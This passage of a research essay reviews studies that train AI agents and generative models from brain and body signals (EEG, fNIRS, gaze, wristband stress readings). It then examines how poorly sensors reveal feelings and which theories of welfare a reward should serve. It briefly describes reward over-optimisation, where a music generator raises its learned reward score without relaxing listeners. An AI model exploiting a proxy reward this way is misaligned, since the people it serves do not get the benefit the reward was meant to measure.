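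The maze recordings contain a mild version of this problem. Some of the agent's mistakes took it into a wrong square, and others left it standing still. Xu and colleagues found that the decoder recognised 77% of the wrong moves but only 72% of the failures to move. Under the 1 − p rule with yes-or-no readings, a failure to move would therefore earn 0.28 on average and a wrong move 0.23. The team suggests that some errors matter more to the observer and provoke a stronger response. If so, the difference is useful information, because the agent needs an extra step to undo a wrong move. But the response could equally be stronger because movement is easier to notice. An agent that learns only from the decoder's output cannot distinguish how serious a mistake is from how visible it is.

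### Blood flow in the forehead

NEURO-LOOP, the framework from Tufts University, is meant to use a slower signal than error-related potentials, which last a fraction of a second. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* covers its first stage, in which the researchers recorded fNIRS from the forehead and tried to decode how well an agent was performing, but didn't train an agent on the result.

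The study recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and analysed data from 23. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird for two to five minutes at a time. In the watching conditions, an agent that began competently switched to worse behaviour at a random point. For example, the robot arm might carry a block smoothly to the wrong place, or jerk about and drop it. Classifiers predicted the quality of the agent's behaviour from five to seven seconds of blood-flow data at a time.

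An F1 score combines the share of a category's cases that a classifier finds with the share of the cases it assigns to that category that are correct. The classifiers averaged 67% for telling optimal from suboptimal behaviour and 46% for telling apart optimal, suboptimal and worst behaviour, where chance would give 50% and 33%. These classifiers were trained on data that included the people they were tested on. For people not in the training data, the two-way scores ranged from 44% to 54% across the six conditions, which is no better than guessing.

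Calibrating the classifiers by retraining them with about a fifth of the new person's data helped somewhat. The researchers report average relative gains of 17% for the two-way task and 41% for the three-way task, both from very low starting scores. Averaged over the conditions in their results, the two-way score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 and the three-way score from 0.29 to 0.41. An attempt to predict the exact size of the agent's errors failed more completely. The predictions explained about 80% of the variation within the group but almost none for new people, and calibration raised the figure for new people to only 23% in the best condition.

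Brains differ, and headbands sit differently on different heads, so some loss was to be expected. The method may also have contributed. Each window of data overlapped with the next by several seconds, so if neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, the classifiers were partly tested on material they had already seen, and the within-group scores would be too high. Attention was another problem. Participants told the researchers that watching the lunar lander and Flappy Bird agents was "boring", and even a signal that takes no effort to give depends on the user caring what the machine does.

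### A simulated car that avoids alarming its driver

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) removed people from the training loop. They recruited 32 volunteers to drive in virtual reality and kept data from 20, excluding those who had motion sickness or didn't engage with the task. The volunteers followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds in one scenario and turned left through traffic that wouldn't give way in the other.

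The team used an EEG response called the P3, a positive peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. It was larger when drivers had to brake for themselves than when an automatic system braked for them, which fits other evidence that the P3 increases with mental effort. The team trained a small neural network to predict from the road scene whether a driver would have a strong P3, and it was right 82% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the simulated car lost up to one point at each moment, in proportion to the predicted chance of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a crash and earned reward for keeping a sensible distance.

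The car was tested in a different virtual town and scored from 0 to 100 on a combination of distance covered and crashes avoided. In the braking scenario, the EEG-trained car scored 79 and plain reinforcement learning scored 16. In the left-turn scenario, the scores were 57 and 45. The strongest alternative was training on human preferences, for which three people had compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips in about ten hours. It scored 66 for braking and 49 for turning. EEG's advantage over preference training is uncertain, because each method had only five training runs and the two braking scores had standard deviations of 31 and 39 points.

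The method also doesn't obviously save time. If each 64-electrode cap takes half an hour to fit, preparing 32 volunteers would take 16 hours. The saving comes later, because the trained network can score a million simulated moments without another volunteer. But Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the network works only for the scenario it was trained on.

It is also unclear how much the brain data contributed. In the braking scenario, the network probably learned that a strong P3 occurs when the car ahead is close and slowing down. A network trained to spot that situation from distance and speed might have made the simulated car just as careful, and none of the five comparison methods tests this. A P3 also signals surprise rather than disapproval. Penalising surprise improved the driving because almost every surprise in this simulator was a hazard. In work where people welcome surprise,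 such as guiding tours or performing comedy, the same reward would train an AI to be dull.

### Text, preferences and gaze

The main experiment on training a language model with EEG is Harada and Oseki's *Cognitive Feedback* (2025), which they believe is the first of its kind. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people who read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to judge whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Harada and Oseki paired the sentences and counted the positive one in each pair as preferred.

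The decoder was a language model, Llama 3, which received the text along with 840 numbers of EEG data for each word. It picked the positive sentence 82.9% of the time with the EEG, 79.3% with the text alone, and 75.4% with random numbers in place of the EEG. So the recordings contained some relevant information, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the text of the review. By the 2q − 1 rule, adding EEG raised the average gap from 59% of its true size to 66%.

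The decoder's choices then served as training data for GPT-2-large, a much older and smaller language model. The training method makes preferred texts more probable without a separate reward model. After training, the model's reviews were more positive. Given the opening of a scathing review, which asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film to make its point, it continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the cast. An AI judge rated the results about as positive as those of models trained on human ratings. But a model trained on the text-only decoder's choices did about as well, so the EEG made little visible difference to the reviews.

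The experiment was also easy for the decoder, because the wording of the sentences determined the right answer. Participants were never asked which sentences they liked, and a positive sentence counted as preferred even if the reader found it dull and enjoyed the negative one next to it.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to the real task. Researchers recorded EEG from twenty-one people as they compared pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained some information about preferences, and they matched the human labels better than AI-generated labels did. Real EEG also did better than random noise. But combining EEG with existing reward models worked no better than using the reward models alone, and that comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to buy headsets. The researchers released the data without reporting that they had trained a generative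 model on it.

Eye movements are easier to collect. Harada and Oseki cite two earlier projects that used them to train language models. Kiegeland and colleagues added eye-tracking data to preference training, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built a reward model from synthetic gaze, which is eye movements that another model predicted from the text. Synthetic gaze takes very little effort to produce and may capture which words readers generally dwell on, but it can't show how a particular reader reacted to an answer, because no one read the answer.

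Chang and colleagues used real readers instead, with software that identified which character of the answer each person was looking at. Many of the features they gave the reward model are based on the idea that people who like an answer spend longer reading it in full. This is often true, but people also look longer at confusing paragraphs. By the 2q − 1 rule, their 64% accuracy with gaze and mouse data leaves 28% of the true gap between the better and worse answer, compared with 10% for the text-only models. Mouse and gaze data therefore improved a reward model more here than EEG did in either text experiment, and most people already own the equipment needed to collect them.

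### Pictures, music and a rising score

Image generators can use brain signals in a closed loop, where the viewer's response to one picture guides the next. *MindPilot* (2026), for example, combines EEG with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The loop searches for pictures that produce a chosen pattern of brain activity, a goal the paper describes as brain modulation. A loop like this can steer the pictures without altering the generator, which is adaptation rather than training. It succeeds when the brain activity reaches its target, whether or not the viewer likes the pictures or benefits from them.

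Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, did train the generator. They wanted MusicGen, a model that composes music, to produce tracks that increase alpha waves, the 8 to 13 Hz brain rhythm associated with relaxed wakefulness. Forty-nine people wore a headband with a single sensor, first in silence with their eyes closed and then with music playing. Between them they heard 43 tracks. The score for a session was the relative change in alpha power:

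$$r = \frac{\alpha_{\text{music}} - \alpha_{\text{silence}}}{\alpha_{\text{silence}}}$$

A rise in alpha power from 10 units to 12 gave a score of 0.2. The team cut each track into seven-second clips and gave every clip the score of the whole session, so a quiet introduction and a loud finale counted as equally relaxing. A reward model learned to predict which of two clips had the higher score. On clips held back for testing, its final error corresponds to giving the higher-scoring clip a probability of about 57%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

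MusicGen then generated new clips, the reward model scored them, and training raised the average score from −3 to 9. By the usual formula for comparing scores, that 12-point gap gives odds of about 160,000 to one that a late clip is more relaxing than an early one, but no listener had yet heard any of these clips.

When people listened to music from either the trained or the untrained model, their alpha power fell below its level in silence. It fell less with the trained model, by about 5,600 units compared with 7,400 in the upper part of the band, but a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance 38% of the time (p = 0.381). Neupane and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say the validation group was too small to detect a modest benefit. The comparison with silence is also hard to interpret because alpha waves are strongest when the eyes are closed,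 so anyone who opened their eyes for the music would have shown a drop whatever was playing.

The music may have become slightly more relaxing, or not at all, but the listeners' responses did not match the reward model's near-certain predictions. Lambert's warning about over-optimisation applies here, since the training procedure could raise the predicted score by producing whatever the reward model scored highly, whether or not it relaxed people. Starting with a bodily signal did not prevent this once a model trained on 43 tracks had replaced the signal.

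### What the results can support

The studies differ in whether anyone trained an AI, and also in how the researchers judged success:

| Study | People and signal | AI trained? | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 5, EEG | Yes, a game player | Winning the game |
| Kim and colleagues | 12, replayed EEG | Yes, a simulated arm | Completing the task |
| Kim | The same 12 | Yes, a simulated arm | Completing the task |
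| *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* | 23, fNIRS | No | Decoder accuracy |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 20, EEG | Yes, a simulated car | Driving score |
| Harada and Oseki | 12, EEG | Yes, a language model | AI judge and sentiment classifier |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | 21, EEG | None reported | Prediction of preferences |
| Chang and colleagues | Online workers, gaze and mouse | Yes, eight language models | AI judge |
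| Neupane and colleagues | 49, EEG | Yes, a music generator | Listeners' alpha power |

The robot and game studies provide reasonable evidence that a person's involuntary response to mistakes can speed up learning when the task rarely provides a reward. They also suggest that moderate accuracy is enough. Neither finding extends far beyond the laboratory yet. The two robot arms learned from the same twelve recordings, so they are closer to one source of evidence than two. Nobody in those experiments reacted to what the arm was learning to do. A live observer might get bored, or get used to the robot's behavior and stop responding to it.

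Of the EEG experiments that trained an AI, only the music study measured people's bodies again afterwards, and it found no reliable improvement. The others used tests suited to robots and cars, whose failures, such as a dropped can or a crash, are easy to recognise. There is no such test for whether an assistant has improved someone's life. Researchers could also label the decoders' training examples because they knew which movements were errors or which reviews were positive, but nobody could label a month of conversations as good or bad for the user with the same confidence.

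The participants were also a narrow group. The fNIRS volunteers were all under 28, the game watchers averaged about 27, and the drivers averaged about 26 and had passed a screening for neurological and psychiatric conditions. The results may not carry over to patients who can't speak or type, who perhaps have the most to gain from the technology. The researchers also didn't have to reconcile people who wanted different things. The robot and game teams trained a separate agent for each person's recordings, and everyone watching the maze agreed that the agent should reach the exit.

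## How much a sensor reveals about what a person feels

Unlike the robot researchers, a company that sells wristbands has no correct labels to train its decoder on. It must work out from a user's pulse and skin conductance whether they are frightened, delighted or climbing the stairs.

### Pulse, sweat and arousal

Sympathetic nerves prepare the body for effort by speeding up the heart and making the skin sweat. Parasympathetic nerves slow the heart at rest but have little effect on the sweat glands. Skin conductance therefore rises with sympathetic activity, whether the cause is bad news or a marriage proposal. Climbing stairs or drinking coffee can produce similar readings in someone who feels no particular emotion.

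A motion sensor solves part of the problem, since the company can discard readings taken while the user is climbing stairs. It doesn't help when the user is sitting on the sofa, laughing at the assistant's jokes.

Heart rate may also carry some information about valence. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, classifies skin conductance and pupil size as measures of arousal, and heart rate, facial muscle activity and the startle reflex as measures of valence. Much of the evidence for this grouping comes from people looking at pictures, whose hearts tend to slow more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones. But the heart speeds up when a person has to run from a threat. A decoder trained on picture data to associate a slow pulse with displeasure could therefore misclassify a panic attack as a pleasant feeling.

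### Reasoning backwards from a reading

Experimenters usually work forwards. They frighten people and find that the pulse rises. The wristband company has to work backwards, from a raised pulse to fear, and this step needs evidence that few other things raise the pulse. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called the backward step reverse inference and criticised colleagues for taking it too easily with brain scans. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a feeling F after a reading R:

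$$P(F \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(R \mid F)\,P(F) + P(R \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

An experiment that frightens people estimates only how often a sensor reading occurs when people are afraid. To infer from the reading how likely a person is to be afraid, a company also needs to know how often the reading occurs without fear and how common fear is.

Poldrack worked through an example with Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. In a database of published brain-imaging comparisons, the area was active in about 19% of those that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. Someone who starts with even odds that a person is using language, and then sees that the area is active, should raise the probability from 50% to 69%. The activity is some evidence of language use, but much less than the phrase "language area" suggests.

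Emotions are also hard to identify from activity in a single brain region. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* notes that the amygdala takes part in fear and the insula in disgust, but that neither region is necessary or sufficient for the experience. According to *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, meta-analyses have found no region that is both consistently and specifically active for a single emotion. Both papers look for patterns spread over many regions. A pattern can be more specific to an emotion than a single region is, but developers still have to test it against the other mental states that users will be in, including states that the scanner studies did not induce.

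### Alarms for a rare feeling

A decoder can perform well in tests and still be wrong most of the times it reports stress. Suppose that it detects 80% of stressful minutes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the others (its specificity), and that a user is stressed for 5% of the day. Out of 1,000 minutes, 50 are stressful and the decoder flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 calm minutes. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are correct:

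$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%$$

The result depends heavily on how common stress is. The same decoder looks excellent in a laboratory where people spend half the session under stress.

| Share of minutes that are stressful | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |

Overall accuracy does not show how many of the decoder's alarms are false. When stress is present in 5% of minutes, the decoder is right 89.5% of the time, while a program that never reports stress is right 95% of the time. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the decoder's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5%.

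A decoder that is too inaccurate to trust on a single alarm can still be useful for training an AI, provided again that its errors don't depend on what the AI does. Suppose one version of the assistant leaves users stressed for 5% of minutes and another for 10%. The decoder raises alarms in 13.5% of minutes with the first version and 17% with the second, so training would favour the first. But if the first version also makes people laugh or go for walks, and this raises false alarms from 10% to 15% of calm minutes, its alarm rate reaches 18.25% and training would favour the second version, which causes twice as much stress.

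### The search for a bodily pattern of each emotion

A decoder with several sensors might do better if each emotion had its own combination of pulse, sweat and breathing. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, looked for such combinations in 202 studies that induced emotions in healthy adults in the laboratory. On average, 59.4% of the bodily variables increased during emotion, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal within each emotion, and differences in method, such as using films instead of imagined scenes, explained little of that variation.

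Two studies in the meta-analysis show the difficulty. Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and their colleagues ran both, and they argue that emotions do have distinct bodily patterns. The figures are effect sizes, and a larger number means a larger rise.

| Emotion | Heart rate, 1990 study | Skin conductance, 1990 study | Heart rate, 1992 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Anger | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
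| Sadness | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Happiness | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In the 1990 study, heart rate distinguished disgust from fear quite well but hardly distinguished fear from anger, and happiness raised skin conductance more than fear did. Two years later, in a different group of people, every heart-rate effect was much smaller, and the effect for fear was now smaller than the effect for sadness.

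Siegel and colleagues prefer the explanation that bodily responses vary within an emotion because the body is preparing for different actions. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and these make different demands on the heart. If that is right, a better sensor won't remove the variation, because it is part of the emotion.

Some research does link particular emotions to bodily changes. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies, in which anger usually raised the heart rate and lowered its variability. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since even a reliable rise in heart rate during anger can't identify anger if fear causes the same rise. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports bodily states that clustered in trials of particular emotions. But its participants were mostly highly educated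 white older adults, and they all watched the film clips in the same order, so tiredness may account for some of the clustering.

The meta-analysis tested emotion categories, leaving valence and arousal for separate work, so it doesn't rule out decoding valence from bodily signals. The wristband company could manage without knowing whether a displeased user is angry or sad, but it would still need to show that its sensors can distinguish displeased users from pleased ones.

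### Faces

Facial expressions are an unreliable guide to valence, even though a smile looks like a direct sign of it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence, covering more than 1,000 published findings by the Association for Psychological Science's count. The association's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, quotes the review's conclusion that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", nor anger from a scowl. Lisa Feldman Barrett told *The Verge* that year that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they concentrate, so a webcam system that relied on scowls would miss most anger and mistake some concentration for anger.

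Even professional actors vary their facial expressions when portraying the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had facial configurations that were even moderately reliable and specific. People also judged the photographs differently when they read the scenarios, so part of the emotion observers see in a face comes from knowing the situation.

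Culture matters too, although researchers disagree about how much. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence in northern Tanzania that people everywhere recognise the same emotions in the same faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a large experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. But a single face can still be ambiguous even when an association holds across tens of thousands of videos. The countries in the larger experiment also share films, advertisements and emojis with each other, but mostly not with the Hadza.

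### From the laboratory to daily life

Site and Lipping list laboratory stress-detection accuracies of 95% and 99% on a public dataset in which graduate students watched video clips, took a stress test, meditated and rested. A decoder trained on these recordings learns to distinguish a stress test from meditation, but the wristband company needs it to distinguish a worrying email from an exciting one, possibly while the user is walking to the train.

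In *Decoding Emotional Valence from Wearables*, Grzeszczyk, Lisowska and colleagues (2023) studied 15 healthy volunteers outside the lab. For two weeks, the volunteers wore Samsung watches and rated ten emotions at least twice a day. Only 216 of their 482 responses came with a usable pulse recording, because some people answered on their phones and some signals were too poor. The team divided the responses into high and low positive feeling, left out those in the middle, and trained a model on the first two-thirds of each person's answers. The model was right 65% of the time on the remaining third.

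That is better than chance, but there are two reasons to doubt that the model decoded valence. The positive emotions on the questionnaire were active, inspired, attentive, determined and alert. Someone dozing happily would score low on most of them, so the model may have detected arousal instead, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They also found no significant correlation between total negative feeling and any feature of the pulse. Because people rarely gave high negative ratings, the researchers changed the question from positive versus negative to positive versus less positive, but an assistant meant to reduce stress would need to tell positive feelings from negative ones.

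The model for fear illustrates the base-rate problem. It was right 62% of the time, but its published precision implies that people reported the same level of fear, almost certainly a low one, in more than 90% of the test answers. A program that always predicted that level would have been right much more often.

The largest test is *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025), from a Leiden University project on depression in students. Students wore Garmin watches for 85 days and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 four times a day. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. For 730 students with enough data, the researchers compared each rating with the watch's average score in the surrounding half-hour.

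When a student's stress rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by 0.49 points, so going from no stress to the top of the scale moved the score by about three points out of 100. The standardised association was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no association. The time of day mattered far more. Scores were about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning, so an assistant trained to lower them would wrongly learn that whatever it does in the morning reduces stress.

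The association also varied widely between students. The spread that Siepe and colleagues estimated implies that it was negative for about a third of them, meaning that the watch's stress readings were slightly lower when they felt more stressed. The team repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and delay, and the effect stayed between 0.17 and 0.67 points. The watch did better on sleep, where the standardised association between hours slept and reported sleep quality was 0.26. For tiredness, it was 0.08 in the expected direction.

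Siepe and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor match. The watch measures arousal, which excitement also raises. "Stress" may mean different things to a physiologist and a student, and the researchers cite a study in which the same model of watch recorded raised stress after a vaccination even in people who noticed no side effects. The manufacturer's algorithm is secret, and more than half of all scores fell into its "no stress" range, with suspiciously many at the upper limit of 25. The self-reports were also flawed, because a single question measured stress and most students answered near the bottom of the scale. The weak association means that nobody should treat the watch's score as a measurement of felt stress, though it doesn't prove that the watch is useless.

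A better formula for calculating stress scores might help a little. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements (2025)* found that plain heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress among the measures it tested, while Garmin's stress score had only marginal predictive value. Garmin's processing had apparently removed some of the useful information.

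How researchers split their data between training and testing affects all these results. Grzeszczyk and colleagues tested their model on later answers from the same 15 people it was trained on, which shows whether it would keep working for existing users. A company that sells wristbands to new customers needs a test on people whose data wasn't used in training. In the NEURO-LOOP study, the decoders did no better than chance on that kind of test, and calibration only partly restored their accuracy.

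### Pain

Pain ought to be easier to decode than stress. It can be intense, most people know when they are in pain, and an experimenter can apply heat to the skin at a known temperature. Tor Wager and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, used this advantage to build the best-known brain measure of a feeling. They recorded functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen throughout the brain, in four studies with 114 healthy people. A learning procedure gave each small volume of the brain a weight, and the signature response is the weighted sum

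$$N = \sum_v w_v a_v$$

where a_v is the activity in volume v and w_v is its weight. A higher N should mean more pain.

In the first study, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, from the anticipation of pain and from the memory of it, with sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%. It reached 93% in a second group of people, using the weights from the first. Most wearable decoders fail this sort of test. In the third study, people who had recently gone through a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partner. The signature separated heat pain from this social pain with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity. In the last study, an opioid painkiller reduced the signature's response.

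The break-up study also shows that comparing two readings is much easier than measuring pain from one. When the researchers used the signature to tell which of two scans of the same person showed more pain, the result was right 95% of the time. This is a reason for developers to compare a user's readings for two answers instead of using a single reading as the reward.

Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues later pooled data from 603 people in 20 studies for *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018). Placebo treatments lowered people's pain ratings by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but lowered the signature by less than a tenth of one. The scans alone can't show whether the placebos changed the experience through brain processes that the signature doesn't cover, or whether people felt nearly as much pain as before and gave lower ratings because they expected to feel better.

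Activity in the usual pain regions isn't enough to establish pain either. Tim Salomons and colleagues (2016), in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, scanned two people born without the ability to feel pain. Normally painful stimuli activated much the same regions in them as in healthy volunteers. This is a clear failure of reverse inference, although the study looked at the general set of regions and not at Wager's weighted pattern.

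Chronic pain is harder still, because there is often no stimulus to switch on and off. Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues (2023), in *First-in-Human Prediction of Chronic Pain State Using Intracranial Neural Biomarkers*, implanted electrodes in the brains of four patients and recorded for months while the patients reported their pain. Decoders could predict whether a patient's pain was high or low, but each patient needed a separate decoder built on their own reports. The researchers hope to use such signals to time pain-relieving electrical stimulation. In 2017, a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain concluded that brain imaging was not reliable enough to prove or disprove that someone has chronic pain. When patients can answer, doctors still assess pain mainly by asking them.

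### Can a decoder correct the reports it learned from?

Most decoders learn from self-reports, so when a wristband indicates stress and the user says she is fine, the company can't assume the wristband is right. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes a related problem of circular reasoning in emotion research. Scientists choose their categories in advance, pick films or music that best separate them, and then treat a successful classifier as evidence that the categories exist in the body.

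A decoder learns from many people's reports of how they feel, so it can average out their errors. Its output for a given person is roughly the average answer from people whose sensor readings looked like hers. If one of them pressed the wrong button and another was in a hurry, the mistakes mostly cancel. The average could then be closer to how she feels than her own hasty answer is.

A short calculation shows when this works. Let ρ be the reliability of the reports, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences in feeling, and let r be the correlation between the decoder's output and the reports. If the errors in the reports are random and unrelated to the readings, then

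$$\text{corr(report, feeling)} = \sqrt{\rho}, \qquad \text{corr(decoder, feeling)} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The decoder is more accurate than a single report only if r is greater than ρ. If the reliability is 0.6, for example, the decoder's correlation with the reports must be above 0.6. The strongest correlation that Grzeszczyk and colleagues found between positive feeling and any one feature of the pulse was 0.29, and Siepe and colleagues' figure for stress was 0.026. By this standard, current wearables are far too inaccurate for their readings to be trusted over users' own reports. A weaker decoder might still improve an estimate that includes the user's answer, or provide an estimate when she hasn't answered.

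Averaging people's answers doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. If employees understate their stress because they think their manager will see the answers, the decoder learns to associate a racing heart in an office with mild stress. Grzeszczyk and colleagues couldn't tell whether their volunteers were usually in good moods or reluctant to admit to bad ones. If they were reluctant, a model trained on their answers would under-report bad moods too.

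Prediction partly avoids this circularity. If a noon stress score predicts how a user describes her day in the evening, or whether she resigns within a month, better than her own noon rating does, the score must contain information that the rating missed. Siepe and colleagues raise this possibility for wearables, whose readings might be useful because they overlap so little with self-reports. But the missing information need not be about a feeling. A raised pulse could predict sick leave because the user is coming down with flu, and learning to lower the score would not require an assistant to distinguish illness from stress.

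### People whose bodies the decoder doesn't fit

Skin tone and hair type may affect how well sensors read a person's signals. Melanin absorbs some of the green light that wrist sensors use, so engineers have worried that these sensors work less well on dark skin. The evidence on whether skin tone affects heart rate readings is mixed. Brinnae Bent and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Sources of Inaccuracy in Wearable Optical Heart Rate Sensors*, tested several devices on 53 people and found no statistically significant difference between skin tones, though errors averaged 30% higher during activity than at rest. A study of that size could miss a moderate difference. Standard EEG caps also make poor contact through thick, tightly curled or braided hair, which can keep people with such hair out of the training data altogether.

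Illness and medication can break the connection between what a sensor measures and what a person feels. Beta blockers limit how far the heart speeds up, and some antidepressants and bladder drugs change how much a person sweats. Diabetes can damage the nerves that control heart rate and sweating. An irregular heartbeat makes heart rate variability almost meaningless as a measure of stress. Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face still while she is enjoying herself, and a decoder trained on other people's smiles would classify her as indifferent.

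In the Leiden project, age, gender and depressive symptoms made no meaningful difference to how well the watch's readings matched the students' reports. But the students averaged 22 years old, about four-fifths were women, and the project excluded anyone with moderate or severe depression. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, by contrast, found that responses to mental stress depended on sex and on a person's usual heart rate variability.

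Personal calibration is the standard remedy. The user answers questions for a week or two while wearing the sensor, and the developer fits a simple model for her:

$$s_i = a_i + b_i \times \text{feeling} + \text{noise}$$

Here a_i is a person's baseline and b_i is how strongly her readings respond. Subtracting the baseline allows comparison between an athlete with a resting pulse of 50 and an office worker with a resting pulse of 75. Dividing by b_i adjusts for people who sweat little, but it also amplifies the noise in their readings. If one user's skin conductance rises by 5 units when she is alarmed and another's by 0.5, and both sensors have noise of 0.5 units, the second user's adjusted signal is ten times as noisy.

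| Problem | Example | What calibration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different baseline | Slow resting pulse | Repair it |
| Weak response | Little sweating | Repair the scale, but amplify the noise |
| No response | Facial paralysis | Nothing; the user needs another sensor |
| Response that changes | New prescription | Repair it until the next change |
| Biased reports | Reluctance to admit distress | Reproduce the bias |

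The association between reported stress and the watch's score may even depend on the season. It was weaker in the two groups of students who took part in summer, and in one of them it averaged zero. Siepe and colleagues could only guess at the cause, but a calibration done in January might not be accurate in July. Calibration also can't establish that one user's "very stressed" is as intense as another's, since it only matches each person's readings to their own use of the scale.

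A user whose readings don't change with her feelings still affects the pooled signal if the company includes her, but her score looks equally calm whatever the assistant does. Training therefore doesn't penalise the assistant for upsetting her, and it adjusts the policy to suit everyone else. Excluding her has the same effect on the policy. The company could instead give more weight to her stated preferences, if she can express them. Some people with severe disabilities can't, and they also can't supply the reports needed for calibration. For these people, developers would have to calibrate their decoders against events that are very likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, such as a favourite song or an injection, or against the judgement of a carer who knows them well.

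## Whether feeling good is the same as faring well

Suppose the wristband company solves these problems and its decoder reports exactly how pleasant or unpleasant each user feels at every moment. A user asks the assistant to check her business plan, and it tells her that the business will lose money. She feels worse for the rest of the evening. The company knows exactly how bad she felt, but whether the assistant harmed or helped her depends on what welfare consists of.

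### Three theories of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Desire theorists hold that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the usual version, what she wants has to happen, but she doesn't have to feel anything when it does. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people and that their value doesn't reduce to enjoyment or satisfied desires.

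A perfect valence signal would have a different role under each theory:

| Theory | Role of the signal | What the company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A measure of welfare at that moment | A rule for combining moments and people |
| Desire theory | Evidence about whether she got what she wanted | Her desires, and the facts about whether they came true |
| Objective list | A measure of one component, if pleasure is on the list | The other components and their weights |

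A hedonist would weigh the user's bad evening against the misery of a later bankruptcy. A desire theorist would ask whether the user mainly wanted to make money or to run her own shop, even at a loss. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would say she gained by learning the truth, even if it changed nothing else.

Some philosophers combine the theories, holding for example that friendship is good for a person only if she enjoys or wants it. The signal would then determine whether a friendship counted toward the user's well-being, but not how much it counted.

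Hedonists also disagree about what to add up. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Suppose a good human life contains 50 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, or 4,000 in total, and a barely conscious oyster gets 0.01 units a year. By Bentham's measure, an oyster that lived for more than 400,000 years would have the better life. Some people accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in kind, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare.

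An assistant can easily fill a user's day with weak pleasures, so the company has to decide whether pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. Five hours of mildly funny videos at a valence of 0.2 add up to 1.0, so they rank above an hour's dinner with an old friend at 0.9. If Mill is right that some pleasures are better in kind than others, that ranking may be wrong even though every reading is accurate.

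A theory of welfare doesn't settle what an AI may do to improve people's welfare. A company could believe that its users would be better off learning Greek and still think it has no right to steer them towards it.

### The moment and the memory

Economists came to favour desire theories partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. They inferred what was good for people from what people chose, and training a chatbot on clicks follows the same logic. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that pleasure can be measured and that people's choices often fail to maximise it. They use "experienced utility" for how good or bad an outcome feels while it lasts, "remembered utility" for how good or bad the person later judges it to have been, and "decision utility" for the weight she gives it when she chooses.

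They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses both toasters equally often. Anyone who studied only his choices would conclude that they were equally good for him.

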